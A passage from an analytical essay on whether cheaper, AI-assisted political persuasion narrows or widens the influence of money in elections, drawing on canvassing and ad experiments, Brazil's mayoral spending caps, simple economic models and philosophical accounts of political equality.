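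Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies with a national canvassing organization in 2015 and 2016. The organization first recruited voters by mail for an online survey on many subjects, so they would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then went to their homes and delivered either a persuasive script or an unrelated one. These conversations guaranteed that voters received the message. But when Kalla and Broockman pooled their studies with earlier ones, personal contact in the last two months before an election had an estimated effect of 0.58 points, with a margin of error from −0.50 to 1.66.

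The canvassers could persuade voters in a primary or well before a general election. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, their visits raised support for the organization's candidate by about 11 points a week later. In Ohio in August 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 6 points by Kalla and Broockman's conversion. That gain had disappeared by election day, and visits in the final weeks had no detectable effect on the Senate race, even initially. Rick Perry's television ads in a Texas race for governor also raised his support many months before the election, but the effect faded within a week, and the same advertising had no effect closer to the vote.

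Campaigns can't solve the problem of fading by waiting until the last week, because late contact also fails. Kalla and Broockman think it fails because voters have by then learned what they care to know from the news and can follow the party label on the ballot. As the table shows, average effects were much larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no such label to follow. The effects are in percentage points of vote choice, except in a few studies that measured approval of a candidate.

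| Source | Contest | Contact | Effect (pp) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues | President, 2016 | One ad | 0.7 | Immediately |
| Hewitt and colleagues | President, 2020 | One ad | 0.8 | Immediately |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Down-ballot, 2018 | One ad | 2.3 | Immediately |
| Kalla and Broockman | General elections | Mail, calls, visits, ads | 0.13 | Mostly near or after the vote |
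| Kalla and Broockman | Ballot measures | Mail, calls, visits | 3.2 | Near or after the vote |
| Kalla and Broockman | Primaries | Mail, calls, visits | 4.5 | Near or after the vote |

The ballot-measure figure is fairly secure, with a margin of error that puts it between 1.4 and 5.0 points. The figure for primaries is not secure, because its range runs from −1.4 to 10.4 points and a few very large estimates from small studies push up the average. Coppock and colleagues also found no advantage for ads in the 2016 presidential primaries over ads in the general election. The general-election ads moved candidates' ratings by 0.123 points more, according to the corrected figure in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, though that difference could easily be chance.

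### Party loyalty or lack of news

The Philadelphia race and the presidential primaries suggest that the type of election matters less than how well voters know the candidates. By the spring of 2016 most Americans had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while a candidate for mayor may be new to many voters.

In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tested two explanations for those small effects during the 2020 presidential race. Voters might ignore campaigns out of party loyalty, or because they have already heard most of what campaigns tell them. In four survey experiments, Broockman and Kalla showed 291 messages to 113,742 people. People were easier to persuade with information about a candidate they knew less about, which fits the second explanation. Loyalty may still matter, but it can't be the only obstacle if new information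 persuades people.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI persuasion. If party loyalty is the main obstacle, cheap AI messages will fail wherever the ballot shows party labels. If familiarity is the main obstacle, they can also work in partisan races where voters know little about the candidates.

Another possible explanation is that voters have had too many messages. Volume can reduce the value of an extra ad, but it doesn't explain why a first visit from a canvasser achieves so little. Kalla and Broockman argued against a simple version of this explanation because campaigns persuaded people in hard-fought primaries and ballot-measure contests, and because the vast majority of voters in their own studies had no other persuasive visit from a canvasser.

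### From president to state treasurer

Television takes a large share of campaign budgets, and television ads are hard to randomize. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* describes a study of television ads from 2000 to 2018 by Lynn Vavreck, one of the researchers behind the 59 survey experiments, and two co-authors. A station broadcasts the same ads across its whole market, so residents of two similar neighboring counties in rural Pennsylvania see different numbers of ads if the border between the Pittsburgh and Johnstown markets runs between them. The study compared such pairs of counties, and also all counties with advertising data, in more than 4,500 races.

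The table shows how much a party's vote share rises when it airs 100 more ads than its opponent in the last two months. Ranges show the results of the two comparisons.

| Office | Gain from 100 extra ads (pp) |
|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

An ad for a state treasurer has more than ten times the effect of an ad for a president. Surveys suggest this is because people know less about candidates for lower offices. Almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but between 20 and 40 percent of people couldn't rate the candidates for House or Senate. Ads also reduced the share of people with no view of a candidate much more in House races than in presidential ones. Ads seem to work by changing minds, because they had little consistent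 influence on which party's supporters turned out.

The researchers estimated that a vote costs about $365 in television ads in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. Ruth has $993,000 left after her gifts to Hale. If she spends it on television ads for him, she can expect to gain him about 5,000 votes. In a race for governor, the same money would gain about 8,000. That supports the premise that money buys votes, but 5,000 votes is less than 0.2 percent of the 3 million cast in the state, so Ruth's money would change the result only if the race were extremely close.

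These prices are higher than the $7 to $100 per persuaded voter that the 2025 chatbot study implied for online ads. The television figures come from election results rather than a policy survey, so they are a better guide to candidate races, although they cover a different kind of ad.

Vavreck told The New Republic that advertising effects are small and fade quickly, but that "small does not mean inconsequential" in a close race. By the study's estimate, a $10 million advantage in one state would gain a presidential candidate about 27,000 votes, enough to have reversed the 2016 result in Michigan or Wisconsin. Such advantages are hard to get in top races because both sides raise a lot of money and largely match each other's ads.

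### Facebook without political ads

Online advertising is closer to the kind of persuasion AI makes cheap, since a campaign can show different messages to small groups. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiments covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week.

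Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, donations or views of the candidates. The experiment was large, but it could rule out only effects larger than about 2.7 points on the margin between Trump and Biden, which is more than the winning margin in several states in 2020.

The ads were also so cheap that they could have been good value even if their effect was too small to detect. Because most people saw ads from their own party, Allcott and colleagues could estimate the return on each party's spending. Their best estimate was 14 net votes per $1,000, counting a voter who switches sides as two, with a margin of error from about −1 to 30. An earlier study of television ads estimated about 6 votes per $1,000. Facebook ads could therefore have been worthless, or up to five times as cost-effective as television.

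Among the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46 percent asked for donations and 26 percent aimed to persuade. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the ads that campaigns ran on Facebook in 2020, and a campaign that spent all its money on persuasion might get a different result.

Other experiments with online ads also found little effect. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million program of social media ads against Trump that ran for eight months in five battleground states. The program targeted voters with low or moderate knowledge of politics, and on average it did not change turnout. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that more than 1.1 million ad views had only a small effect on precinct results in a 2018 Florida House race.

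Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that even the positive findings probably overstate what campaigns achieve. A study that isolates one ad tests it away from the noise of a real election, and often away from the time when voters feel most attached to their party. This criticism applies most to the survey experiments, including those with AI.

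### What happens when law caps spending

Even if money buys only a few votes, a cap on spending can affect who decides to run, which studies of ads can't detect. US courts don't allow mandatory spending caps, so the evidence comes from elsewhere.

In 2015, during the "Car Wash" investigation into bribes at the state oil company Petrobras, Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations and its Congress limited what candidates for mayor could spend. The limit in each town was either 100,000 reais (about $30,000) or 70 percent of the most any candidate there had spent in the previous election, whichever was higher.

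An inflation adjustment then created something close to an experiment. The government raised the flat limit by 8 percent and the 70 percent limits by about 34 percent. As a result, a town where the top spender in 2012 had spent slightly less than 142,858 reais got a cap of about 108,000 reais, while a similar town where the top spender had spent slightly more got a cap of about 134,000.

Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, compared towns on either side of that line in the 2016 elections. In the towns with stricter caps:

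- About 9 percent more people ran for mayor. An average race had three candidates, so this was about one extra candidate for every four towns.
- The average candidate was 40 percent less wealthy.
- Re-election rates were 11 percentage points lower. Across Brazil, about 48 percent of mayors who ran again won.

These effects are large given that the caps differed by about a quarter. They fit the equality argument, which is partly about whether people without money can compete. In the version published in 2022, Avis and colleagues also found no significant short-run improvement in education or health under the mayors. A more open contest doesn't guarantee better government, though four years or less may be too short to see a difference in schools or hospitals.

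Avis and colleagues also cite a study of Canadian federal elections by Milligan and Rekkas (2008), in which higher spending limits were associated with more spending by incumbents, fewer candidates and lower turnout. The study relied on stronger assumptions to separate the effect of the limits from other differences between districts, but its results are in the same direction as Brazil's.

### Do caps protect incumbents?

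The Brazilian result contradicts the claim that caps protect incumbents, at least for the caps in that election.

To explain why, Avis and colleagues built a model of the races in which candidates decide whether to run and how much to spend. Incumbents raised money more easily, so they spent more and a cap was more likely to hold them back. They were also spending at a level where extra money bought fewer votes. A 1 percent increase in spending raised a challenger's vote share by 0.74 percent and an incumbent's by 0.64 percent. An additional vote cost the average challenger about $6.60 and the average incumbent about $8.10.

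The model also supports part of what opponents of caps believe. If all candidates in a town spent the same amount, the incumbent would still be the most likely to win, because incumbents use money more effectively. But the incumbent's chances were even better without a cap.

Avis and colleagues then used the model to estimate the effect of caps that Brazil hadn't tried. Cutting a cap from 100,000 to 50,000 reais would lower the average incumbent's vote share by 6 points. If no new candidates could enter, as might happen in a system with two dominant parties, the loss would be 3 points. A cap of 25,000 reais would cost the incumbent 14 points, and more than half of that loss would come from new challengers entering.

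Several features of Brazil make it risky to apply these figures to the United States. Brazil gives candidates free television and radio time, allotted by their parties' seats in Congress, so a challenger can become known without buying airtime. A very low cap in a country without free airtime might have the effect opponents fear. Brazil also had no equivalent of super PACs. Candidates and parties had to do the spending themselves, and a candidate who broke the cap faced a fine of five to ten times the excess and an eight-year ban from office. In New York City, by contrast, candidates who accepted spending limits still faced record spending by outside groups.

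American evidence on whether spending caps protect incumbents is indirect. Gerber's finding that incumbents' money wins Senate races suggests that caps could help challengers. Levitt (1995) thought that narrowing the spending gap between incumbents and challengers would change results less than people expected, because neither side's money did much. Neither supports the claim that caps generally protect incumbents. A cap could still plausibly protect them if it were so low that challengers couldn't introduce themselves to voters, so the level of a cap matters more than whether one exists.

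### Where cheaper messages could matter

In a presidential or Senate race, AI can make ads cheaper without giving voters much reason to change their minds. Most voters already know the parties and a good deal about the candidates, and both campaigns can already afford plenty of ads. The canvassing studies also give reason to doubt that AI conversations will change many votes. In the US election experiment described earlier, chatbots changed people's stated choice of candidate by a few points right after a conversation. But human canvassers also talked with voters, and in the final weeks of general elections they had almost no effect on average. AI may do better because it can produce more facts and arguments, but nobody has shown this in a real general election.

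The savings from AI are also small in these races. In the earlier example of an ad with 10 million views, production cost half a cent per view. If delivery costs 5 cents a view, free production lowers the total cost by about 9 percent.

Suppose a candidate for county judge pays $20,000 to produce an ad and shows it once to each of 40,000 voters. Production costs 50 cents a view and delivery costs 5 cents. If AI makes the ad for almost nothing, the cost per view falls by about 90 percent, from 55 cents to about 5. AI therefore saves the most per view in small contests, where voters often know the least about the candidates. Candidates who could not afford an ad can now run one, and so can donors who want to defeat them.

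The advantage would shrink if every candidate in the race used the same tools, or if local voters began to get as many messages as voters in battleground states do. Messages would also have less effect once voters had learned something about both sides. But the advantage is large to begin with. By Kalla and Broockman's averages, a campaign that contacted every voter shortly before a general election would gain about 0.13 points, while a ballot-measure campaign would gain more than that by contacting one voter in twenty.

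## Whether cheaper persuasion narrows the gap between rich and poor

In a race for county judge, free ad production lets candidates who could never advertise before do so, but it also saves money for the donors who want to defeat them. To see who gains more, suppose one campaign has $10 million, its opponent has $1 million, and persuasion gets cheaper for both by the same proportion.

Inequality between a rich campaign and a poor one can be measured as a ratio or as a gap, and the two can move in opposite directions. If the rich campaign wins 100,000 votes and the poor one wins 10,000, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the gap is 90,000 votes. The ratio describes how unequal their influence is, while the gap can decide an election. Four simple models, which differ in how voters respond to messages and how campaigns reach voters, show how a lower price affects each measure.

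### Shares of attention

Suppose voters notice only a few of the political messages they get, so that each campaign's influence equals its share of all the messages sent:

share = own messages / all messages

If one campaign has $10 million to spend on messages and another has $1 million, they can send 10 million and 1 million messages at $1 each, or 1 billion and 100 million at 1 cent each. The larger campaign sends about 91 percent of the messages in both cases, because the lower price multiplies both totals by 100.

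This result assumes all the money goes on sending messages. Suppose instead that each campaign first has to spend $500,000 making an ad. The larger campaign has $9.5 million left and the smaller one has $500,000, so the split is 95 to 5. If AI makes the ad for free, the split becomes 91 to 9, nearly doubling the smaller campaign's share. AI helps the poorer side here by removing a fixed cost, one that stays the same however many people see the ad. Once that cost is gone, cheaper messages don't help the poorer side any further.

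Cheaper messages can hurt a poorer campaign that relies on enthusiastic supporters. Suppose one campaign spends $10 million on messages and its rival spends $1 million, while each side's supporters post another 5 million messages for free. When paid messages cost $1 each, the richer campaign accounts for 15 million of the 21 million messages, or 71 percent. When they cost 1 cent each, its share rises to about 91 percent, because the free messages are then less than 1 percent of the total.

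### Constant returns

Now suppose every dollar persuades as many voters as the last. At $100 per persuaded voter, the campaigns gain 100,000 and 10,000 votes. At $10, they gain 1 million and 100,000. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the gap has grown from 90,000 votes to 900,000.

A richer campaign that trailed by 200,000 votes would lose at the higher price and win at the lower one. Cheaper persuasion would then make money more decisive, even though the poorer side had also become ten times as effective. But each extra dollar can't keep winning the same number of votes. In a state where 3 million people vote, a campaign would run out of persuadable voters well before it had persuaded a million people.

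### Saturation

Saturation is the point beyond which further messages to the same audience change almost no more minds. A simple formula for an audience that gradually saturates is:

effect = x / (x + 10 million)

Here x is the number of exposures a campaign buys, and the effect is a share of the maximum that messaging could achieve. Ten million exposures produce half of that maximum. The table shows each campaign's effect as the price of an exposure falls.

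| Price per exposure | $10 million campaign | $1 million campaign | Ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| $1 | 50.0% | 9.1% | 5.5 | 40.9 |
| 32 cents | 75.8% | 23.8% | 3.2 | 51.9 |
| 10 cents | 90.9% | 50.0% | 1.8 | 40.9 |
| 1 cent | 99.0% | 90.9% | 1.1 | 8.1 |

The ratio falls at every step, so by that measure cheaper persuasion always helps the poorer side. But the gap widens until the price per exposure falls to about 32 cents, then begins to close. While exposures are expensive, neither side is close to saturating the audience, so a lower price mostly helps the larger campaign. Once the larger campaign has reached nearly everyone it can persuade, the smaller one catches up.

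Near-free production may not make reaching voters cheap enough to close the gap. If reaching a voter still costs 5 cents, roughly the price of a YouTube ad view in the 2025 chatbot study, the larger campaign achieves 95 percent of the maximum and the smaller one 67 percent.

### An auction for attention

In the saturation model, only a campaign's budget limits how many exposures it can buy. But voters have limited time, and campaigns bid against each other for it. Suppose two campaigns have $10 million and $1 million, and each spends 40 percent of its budget on making ads. If voters will watch 55 million political ads in total, the campaigns bid their remaining $6 million and $600,000 for those views. The price settles at 12 cents a view, and the campaigns get 50 million and 5 million views.

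If AI makes the ads for free, both campaigns spend their savings bidding for views. Together they now have $11 million to spend on the same 55 million views, so the price rises to 20 cents a view and each campaign gets as many views as before. The $4.4 million they saved goes to the platforms and television stations that sell the views.

### Which contests fit which model

Races for lower office look most like the constant-returns model. Voters know little about the candidates, so each ad changes more votes. If only one side is well funded, a lower price could multiply its lead for some time before its ads saturated the voters. These races already attract a lot of money. Greenwood reports that advertisers spent about $3.02 billion on down-ballot races in the 2026 cycle, compared with $2.6 billion on races for governor and $2.4 billion on House races. Cheap production helps most when the poorer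 candidate couldn't otherwise afford an ad.

The most prominent races look more like the saturation model. Advertisers spent $600 million on the 2026 Texas Senate race, or about $32 for each of the state's roughly 18.6 million registered voters. At 5 cents a view, that money would buy more than 600 views per voter. Few voters who ignored the first several hundred would respond to another.

The results of some expensive contests fit this model. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) reports that in three of the most expensive Democratic primaries, rivals heavily outspent the eventual winner on television and radio. But the winners might have been popular enough to win even if their opponents had advertised more, and journalists have reason to pick out surprising races. The same objections apply to Senator Cornyn's expensive defeat in Texas.

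The national result is even weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Both Chambers as Republicans Outspend Them on Ads* (2026) reported that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the 2026 cycle, although they spent $5.11 billion on ads and Republicans spent $5.51 billion. That 8 percent advantage is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in the models. President Trump's approval rating was also falling, which could easily have outweighed the extra ads.

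Political texting resembles the shares-of-attention model. A voter who gets five texts a day and reads one is most likely to read one from whichever side sends the most. When texts get cheaper, the voter gets more of them, but each campaign's share of the voter's attention stays the same.

The sale of television ad time in the last weeks before an election comes closest to an auction, because stations have a limited number of ad breaks. Broadcast and cable took about 61 percent of political ad spending through October 28, 2026, down from nearly 72 percent in the whole 2022 cycle, according to figures from The Wrap quoted in Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026). Streaming more than doubled its take and overtook cable.

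That shift gives campaigns more ad slots to buy, which should slow the rise in prices. Campaigns also bid against companies selling cars and insurance, so their AI savings would raise prices by less than in the model. Federal law also gives poorer candidates some protection by entitling candidates to a station's lowest rate shortly before an election, while super PACs pay market rates.

### The internet as a precedent

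The internet made publishing nearly free, so the past thirty years offer a test of whether cheaper communication reduces the advantage of wealth. In *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (1995), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, observed that the rich find it easier to speak than the poor do. He expected electronic distribution to shift control from publishers and broadcasters to speakers and listeners. He predicted that wealth would still matter but would be "a good deal less relevant than it is today."

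In a passage republished on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025), he also noted the main obstacle: people who can publish to the whole world may still find that nobody listens. Advertising would still cost money, and well-funded newsletters would attract more readers than poorly funded ones. He thought word of mouth and good reviews could partly make up for this.

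Reviewing the results 26 years later in *What Cheap Speech Has Done*, Volokh (2021) found that ordinary people could reach large groups more easily than ever, though inequalities of wealth, fame and credentials remained. In a footnote to the version serialized on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that money for advertising, or a contact in the established media, still makes it easier to get noticed. He claimed that poor speakers can now have a considerable audience, even if it is smaller than a rich speaker's.

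Volokh's review also describes drawbacks of this greater equality. A newspaper that prints a lie can lose a lawsuit and its reputation, but a person with no assets has little to lose, so courts and prosecutors have turned more often to injunctions and criminal law. People also pressured social media companies to remove hoaxes and extremist speech, which gave private companies back some of the control over public debate that newspapers and broadcasters had lost to cheap publishing.

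Other research supports his view that the internet widened access. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Campaigns' Facebook Ad Use Depends on Timing, Goals* describes a study of the 2018 midterms, which found that many more candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, especially in down-ballot races. Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2021) concluded that social media makes it cheaper for new candidates to inform their constituents, and so may lower the barriers to entering politics. Both findings fit the fixed-cost version of the shares model, in which cheap production and distribution bring in people who were previously shut out.

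Total spending on federal elections rose as communication became cheaper. If cheap communication had made political money unimportant, donors might have been expected to give less. The table covers presidential election cycles. The totals through 2012 come from *The Money Behind the Elections* by OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money, and are adjusted for inflation using the consumer price index. The later totals and their inflation adjustments come from the local broadcaster WENY.

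| Election | Total federal spending ($ billion) | In 2024 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 2004 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 2008 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 2012 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 2016 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 2020 | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| 2024 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

Federal campaign spending nearly tripled in real terms between 2000 and 2024. The closest comparison for the 2026 midterms is 2002, when all federal campaigning cost $2.18 billion, or about $4 billion in today's money. Congressional candidates raised $3.56 billion for 2026, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026), and outside groups spent $3.69 billion. Together that is $7.25 billion, not counting most of the parties' own spending.

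The advertising total for 2026 covers state as well as federal races, so it doesn't belong in the table. Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026) quotes CNBC's figure of $12.06 billion, about three times the total for the 2018 midterms.

Cheap communication did not necessarily cause the rise in spending. Real spending was flat between 2012 and 2016, while social media was spreading, and then more than doubled by 2020. Part of that jump came from Michael Bloomberg, who spent $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic nomination, according to The Fulcrum. Court decisions in 2010 had also opened the way for super PACs, and the internet made it cheaper to ask millions of people for donations.

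Total spending also doesn't measure how equally people contribute, since it can rise because millions of people give $20 or because a few give $20 million. In 2026, the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave $849 million to the Republican side and $173 million to the Democratic side, according to Semblen. The internet let many more people speak and give, but a few donors could still outspend millions of small ones.

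The internet is also only a partial precedent for AI, because it mainly cut the cost of distributing speech. The legal scholar Alan Chen (2021), in *Cheap Speech Creation*, argued that falling production costs matter in their own right, because easy-to-use tools let more people create things worth distributing. AI continues that trend, and unlike the internet, it can also try to persuade people in thousands of conversations at once. If voters choose to have those conversations, a poorer campaign could gain more from AI than it did from websites and social media.

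### Access to capable AI

All four models assume that both campaigns have equally good tools. Campaigners who think outsiders will benefit from AI go further and say it will cancel out the advantage of money. Mark Meckler, president of the conservative group Convention of States Action, said in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* that a candidate who learns to use AI well can make a commercial in a few hours as good as one from a candidate with $50 million. He predicted a wave of primary wins by candidates without much money.

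Meckler offered no measurements of these savings. His claim about production is plausible, but a candidate with a good commercial still has to pay to show it. He also expected AI to replace the consultants who charge about 15 percent for placing ads. That would save the larger campaign $1.5 million and the smaller one $150,000, leaving the ratio at 10 to 1.

The election results in the same article are for candidates who had money. Of 20 candidates in the Texas and North Carolina primaries who received funding connected to the AI industry, only one lost. This doesn't prove that the money worked, since donors may have picked likely winners, but it isn't evidence that AI tools can make up for a lack of money either.

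A poorer campaign can still get very good AI by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models.

That lag probably matters little for persuasion. In the 2025 UK experiments, training with far more computing power made models little more persuasive, and persuasion training let a small open model match a much larger commercial one. Differences between companies were larger. In the November 2025 comparison, the most persuasive commercial model persuaded about 1.6 times as many people as the least persuasive.

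Even that difference is small compared with a tenfold difference in budgets. If votes gained are proportional to spending, a campaign with ten times its rival's budget would gain 10 times as many votes if both used the same model, about 6 times as many if it had the least persuasive model and its rival had the most persuasive, and about 16 times as many if those models were swapped. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than how well it persuades each of them, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness.

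Cheap AI persuasion could widen the gap between rich and poor if large companies, campaigns and governments are best able to deploy the most capable systems, or narrow it by helping small charities and activists compete with better-funded opponents. Even with equal access to AI, the companies that build the systems could influence contests by deciding what their models will argue for.

Money also buys testing and data that improve how a campaign uses AI. Hewitt and colleagues' simulated campaign did best by spending more than a tenth of its media budget on testing ads. For the larger campaign, a tenth is $1 million, which is the smaller campaign's whole budget. The larger campaign can also afford better data on which voters are undecided and which conversations worked. AI-simulated voters might make testing cheap enough for both, if campaigns can show that the simulations predict how real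 voters respond.

### When a ruling group can reshape opinion

In the four models, two campaigns compete for votes and the contest ends on election day. In *Polarization by Design* (2025), Nadav Kunievsky, a researcher at the University of Chicago, studies what powerful people would do over many years if they could cheaply change public opinion. The model has a ruling group, or "elite," that can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it.

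In each period the elite learns which of two policies it wants, and this preference can change at random between periods. The elite can then pay to shift public support before the decision. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. The model leaves open whether the elite wants what is best for the public or only for itself.

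Suppose getting its way is worth $100 million to the elite, and the cost of moving opinion rises with the square of the distance, so that 10 points cost $25 million and 20 points cost $100 million. If this is the last decision the elite will make, it will pay for a shift of up to 20 points. When its preferred policy has 35 percent support, the elite needs 15 more points to reach 50 percent, so it pays about $56 million and gets the policy. At 25 percent support, it would have to pay about $156 million, so it gives up.

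If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the elite can move opinion by as much as 40 points for its $100 million, enough to overturn the majority it previously could not afford to overturn. If the first 10 points cost less than $4 million, it could overturn even unanimous opposition with the same budget.

An elite that expects to make more decisions also plans for the next one, when it might want the opposite policy. A public split 50–50 is the cheapest to move either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or pushes it toward an even split. He calls this a "polarization pull," defining polarization as closeness to an even split. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion toward that split faster.

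Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, and the two take turns in power. An even split is now risky for the ruling elite, because its rival can overturn the majority next time at almost no cost. The ruling elite may instead push opinion far enough that its rival won't find it worth reversing. In the example, at the original cost, it would raise support for a policy from, say, 60 percent to 70, and the rival would then have to pay the full $100 million to bring it back to 50. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock." The rival leaves the policy in place regardless of its own preference, so the first elite benefits next time only if its preference hasn't changed.

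Competition can therefore produce more agreement, but cheaper persuasion makes the semi-lock harder to maintain. When AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter of its original level, the elite has to raise support to 90 percent to deter its rival. When the first 10 points cost less than $4 million, no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's computer simulations of a long contest, lopsided majorities can last when persuasion is expensive, but opinion converges on an even split when it is very cheap. He proved the single-elite results in general, but the long-run results with two elites depend on the costs and other values he chose.

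In Kunievsky's model, only the elite in power can pay to change opinion. Its rival can't do so until it takes power, and ordinary citizens never can. Public opinion initially limits what rulers can do, but cheaper persuasion weakens that limit. In the saturation model, a lower price helps the poorer campaign because it can buy messages too, which Kunievsky's citizens can't do. The elite's advantage would probably be smaller in a country where opponents and citizens could also use cheap AI.

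The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it until someone pays to move it again, but the experiments cast doubt on this. In the contest with human experts, most of the AI's effect disappeared within five to ten months. If opinions revert that quickly, the elite has little reason to prepare the public for decisions several years away, and it would have to pay for persuasion again before each one.

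## The equality argument when persuasion is cheap

Even if the ruling elite in Kunievsky's model used its power to give the public exactly the policies it needs, the philosopher Harry Brighouse would object. He argues that a kind dictator who shares out wealth equally still wrongs the people who have no say. Most people who make the equality argument agree with him, but they disagree about what should be equal among citizens.

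### Influence, opportunity and attention

Some people think citizens should have equal influence, meaning that each affects political outcomes about as much as anyone else. A more common view is that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence politics, whether or not they use it. Others care most about public attention and want each citizen, or each side, to have a fair share of it.

Wodak (2024) describes equal opportunity for political influence as the orthodox view among philosophers in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*. Queralt and González-Ricoy explain in *The ballot and the wallet* that rich and poor citizens may have the same legal right to campaign, but the right is often worth less to the poor. John Rawls called his version of equal opportunity the "fair value" of political liberties. He wanted people who are "similarly gifted and motivated" to have roughly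 the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their class. Joshua Cohen likewise holds that these chances should not depend on socioeconomic position. Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it keeps some citizens from ranking above others, and he too wants the state to equalize opportunity and leave people free to use it unequally.

The legal scholar Richard Hasen applies the idea to campaign money in his book *Plutocrats United*. According to *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, he accepts that the American campaign finance system is corrupt but thinks its conflict with political equality is the more fundamental problem.

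These writers don't mind if enthusiasts have more influence than other people. Brighouse imagines Julian, who loves public life, and Sandy, who would rather work on his psychic talents. Brighouse sees nothing wrong with Julian having more influence because Sandy stays home. Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem about talent, asking whether anyone who wants equal influence must treat the greater influence of charismatic or experienced people as a defect and try to remove it.

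Dworkin judged political arrangements by their results and did not treat political equality as a separate ideal. He favored roughly equal voting power because it tends to produce laws that suit the whole population. He still supported limits on campaign spending, because people who can't get a hearing take part in politics on worse terms than people who can.

Wealth seems different from talent and effort as a source of political influence for two reasons. First, people accept unequal incomes for economic reasons, such as rewarding work that customers want, and these don't justify giving high earners more say over the law. Sheff (2010), in *The Myth of the Level Playing Field*, says equality-minded reforms share the aim of stopping an accepted economic inequality from becoming an unacceptable political one. Second, a rich speaker can buy an audience without having to interest people, as an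 eloquent speaker must.

The reason about audiences is stronger than the one about luck. A gift for speaking is as unearned as an inheritance, so someone who objects to wealth only because it is a matter of luck should object to eloquence too.

Wodak rejects the orthodox view and defends equal influence. His example is Australia, which from 1962 to 1983 gave its First Nations citizens the right to vote but exempted them from the legal duty that applied to everyone else. They had the same opportunity to vote as other Australians, but many accounts suggest that far fewer of them voted. Wodak thinks this made them less than political equals, and that only a theory about actual influence explains why. He also doubts that Rawls can treat motivation as a fair source of inequality, because poverty and neglect are among the reasons people give up on politics.

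The idea of a fair share of attention appears in Rawls's reasoning. He thought the public forum has limited space, so people with more money can crowd out people with less. That makes political speech unlike most goods, such as food, because nobody gets a larger share of the audience if everyone sends twice as many messages.

### Whether money still buys influence

In the four models of cheaper persuasion, one campaign had $10 million and the other had $1 million. But the equality argument is ultimately about citizens, and the difference between Ruth and her neighbor with $50 is far larger.

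If a vote in a Senate race costs an estimated $200 in television ads, Ruth's remaining $993,000 gains about 5,000 votes and her neighbor's $50 gains a quarter of one. Suppose Hale is behind by between zero and 300,000 votes, with every margin equally likely. Ruth then has about a 1 in 60 chance of changing the result, and her neighbor's chance is less than one in a million.

If AI cut the price of a vote to $20, both chances would rise tenfold, Ruth's to about 1 in 6 and her neighbor's to about 1 in 120,000. The ratio between them would stay the same, but Ruth would gain 15 percentage points and her neighbor almost nothing. AI is unlikely to make television that cheap, because most of the $200 pays for airtime, but the example shows what would happen if each dollar bought more votes.

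Saturation lets the $1 million campaign catch up with its rival but barely helps Ruth's neighbor. Under the saturation formula in the earlier example, when an exposure costs 1 cent, Ruth achieves about 91 percent of the maximum effect and her neighbor 0.05 percent. In the models where campaigns compete for a fixed amount of attention, a lower price doesn't change their shares. None of the four models gives a citizen with $50 as much influence as a citizen with $1 million. About 20,000 people giving $50 each could match Ruth, but someone would have to organize them.

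Money still buys influence, though often not much, and it buys the most where voters hardly know the candidates. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure, and that changing opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult. If so, the equality argument is fairly weak for the contests that attract the most money and stronger for ballot measures and minor offices, with or without AI.

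Rawls's principle also covers the chance to hold office, and cheap persuasion probably helps people without money get that chance, such as a candidate for county judge who can now afford to make an ad. Brazil's spending caps drew more candidates, and less wealthy ones, into races for mayor, and cheap production could have some of the same effect without a cap. This somewhat weakens the case for limiting money to open up public office, at least where candidates can also reach voters cheaply.

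### Equal advocates and unequal budgets

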